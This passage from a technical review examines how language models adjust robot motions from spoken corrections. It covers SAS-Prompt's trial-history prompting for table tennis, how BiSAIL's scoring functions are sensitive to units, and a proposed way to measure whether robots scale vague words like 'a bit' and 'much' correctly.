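Llama 3 had no record of what earlier joint values had done. *SAS-Prompt* (Ben Amor, Graesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model such a record. The robot plays table tennis with a controller that can hit the ball but can't aim it. The controller outputs a speed for each of eight motors, and the language model picks a factor to multiply each speed by.

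The prompt contains earlier trials, each with its eight factors, the path of paddle and ball, and the place where the ball landed. It also contains a goal in words, such as "Hit the ball as far right as possible!" The model then works in four steps:

1. It summarises the trials in a table.
2. It picks the trial that comes closest to the goal.
3. It analyses how each factor affects the ball.
4. It proposes eight new factors.

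The robot tries them, and the software adds the result to the prompt for the next round. In the first 24 trials on the real robot, the ball always landed in a narrow strip on the left of the table. By the fourteenth round, the robot reliably hit the far right, and the model had identified one factor that moved the ball to the right when raised.

In simulation, the team ran 20 experiments of 30 rounds for each of three goals:

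| Goal | Mean distance from the goal in the first trials | Mean distance after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Far right | 0.68 m | 0.23 m |
| Top edge | 1.04 m | 0.27 m |
| Left corner | 1.28 m | 0.34 m |

The gains are large, although the first column averages all the starting trials. The best of them would be a stricter comparison.

The model was not as good at choosing among existing trials. Given 100 trials and ten different goals, it picked the best one 39.4% of the time and one of the best ten 83.7% of the time. Ben Amor and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Pro minimise two standard mathematical functions without seeing their formulas. It beat four other methods in three of four tests, while Adam, a common method for training neural networks, did best in the fourth. The model lowered the starting values by 61% and 80% with two variables but by only 20% and 43% with eight, although the team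 considers it particularly strong with more variables.

None of the goals specified a relative amount, such as "a bit further right". The method should handle such goals well, because the prompt contains the landing positions in metres, which show whether the ball moved 5 centimetres or 50. The same kind of record would help with the cup, because knowing that a weight of 1 gave 50 centimetres and a weight of 2 gave 67 would give the model some basis for choosing the next weight. The drawback is that the robot may need dozens of attempts to follow one instruction, which is fine for table tennis but much less so for feeding someone.

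### BiSAIL: a search without a stated amount

*Adapt as You Say* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BiSAIL, a system that changes the motions of two-armed robots. GPT-4o receives the correction, an image and the positions of the grippers and objects, and writes a function that scores how well a motion fits the correction. BiSAIL then draws 32 motions from a network trained on a million computer-generated ones. Over four rounds, it keeps mostly high-scoring motions and varies them, while the policy for the original task and a rule for coordinating the arms limit the changes. Afterwards, GPT-4o compares the old and new motions and can revise the scoring function for another attempt.

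No step in this process sets the size of the change. If GPT-4o's function peaks at 20 centimetres from the cup, the search favours that distance. If the function rewards more distance without a peak, the arm moves as far from the cup as the search and the original task allow.

Even the unit can matter. The software keeps a motion with a probability proportional to

exp(ζR),

where R is the score and ζ a constant. Take ζ = 1 and two motions that differ by 10 centimetres in their distance from the cup. If the function counts distance in metres, the software favours the further one by a factor of only 1.1. If it counts in centimetres, the factor is about 22,000. Unless the code rescales the scores, two functions that rank all motions identically can therefore produce changes of different sizes.

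In a test with ten objectives on a bowl-shelving task, 86.8% of BiSAIL's new motions agreed with the feedback. On real robots, its average success was 76% to 77%, compared with 59% to 62% for a version of Yell At Your Robot that Li and colleagues trained. Neither measure shows whether a motion went 2 centimetres further away or 20. Li and colleagues note that BiSAIL changes only where the arms move and can't adjust speed, acceleration or force, so it can't carry out a correction such as "slower".

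### How to test the size of a change

*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* measures how language models turn vague intensity words into numbers in function calls. Earlier research that it reviews found that people tend to agree on the order of vague words such as "many" and "most" even when they attach different numbers to them, and that language models' numbers for words of probability often differ from people's. A model could make "much slower" a larger change than "a bit slower" and still get both amounts wrong, so a test on a robot must measure the amounts as well as their order.

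For that, the experimenters need to know what the user wanted. After giving a correction, the user could set the intended speed or distance with a slider while watching a simulation of the result. Asking for it beforehand would be risky, because people might then put the number into the sentence. Let Φ be the feature's value before the correction, Φ* the value the user wanted and Φ′ the value measured in the robot's next motion. Then

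r = (Φ′ − Φ)/(Φ* − Φ)

is the share of the intended change that the robot made. A value of 1 is perfect, and a negative value means the wrong direction. If the arm is at 10 centimetres and the user wants 20, moving to 15 gives r = 0.5 and moving to 40 gives r = 3. Above 2, the robot has moved in the right direction but ended up further from the user's wish than it started.

The test must measure the robot's motion, not the weight or reference speed. It should also start from several speeds and distances, and include each comparative alone, with "a bit" and with "much". Twenty users, three starting points and these three wordings would give 180 corrections for one feature. The software could replay each sentence five times from the same starting point, giving 900 simulated runs with no extra work for the users.

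The replays separate two kinds of variation. If r differs between identical runs, the system is inconsistent, and a coarser scale or a lower temperature might help. If r is steady for each user but differs between users, the users mean different amounts by the same words, and the system would have to learn what each person means by "a bit". The experimenters should also ask whether the user noticed the change, and count the corrections until the user is satisfied. A robot that makes only 60% of the intended change each time has less than 7% of the original gap left after three corrections, which many users may find good enough.
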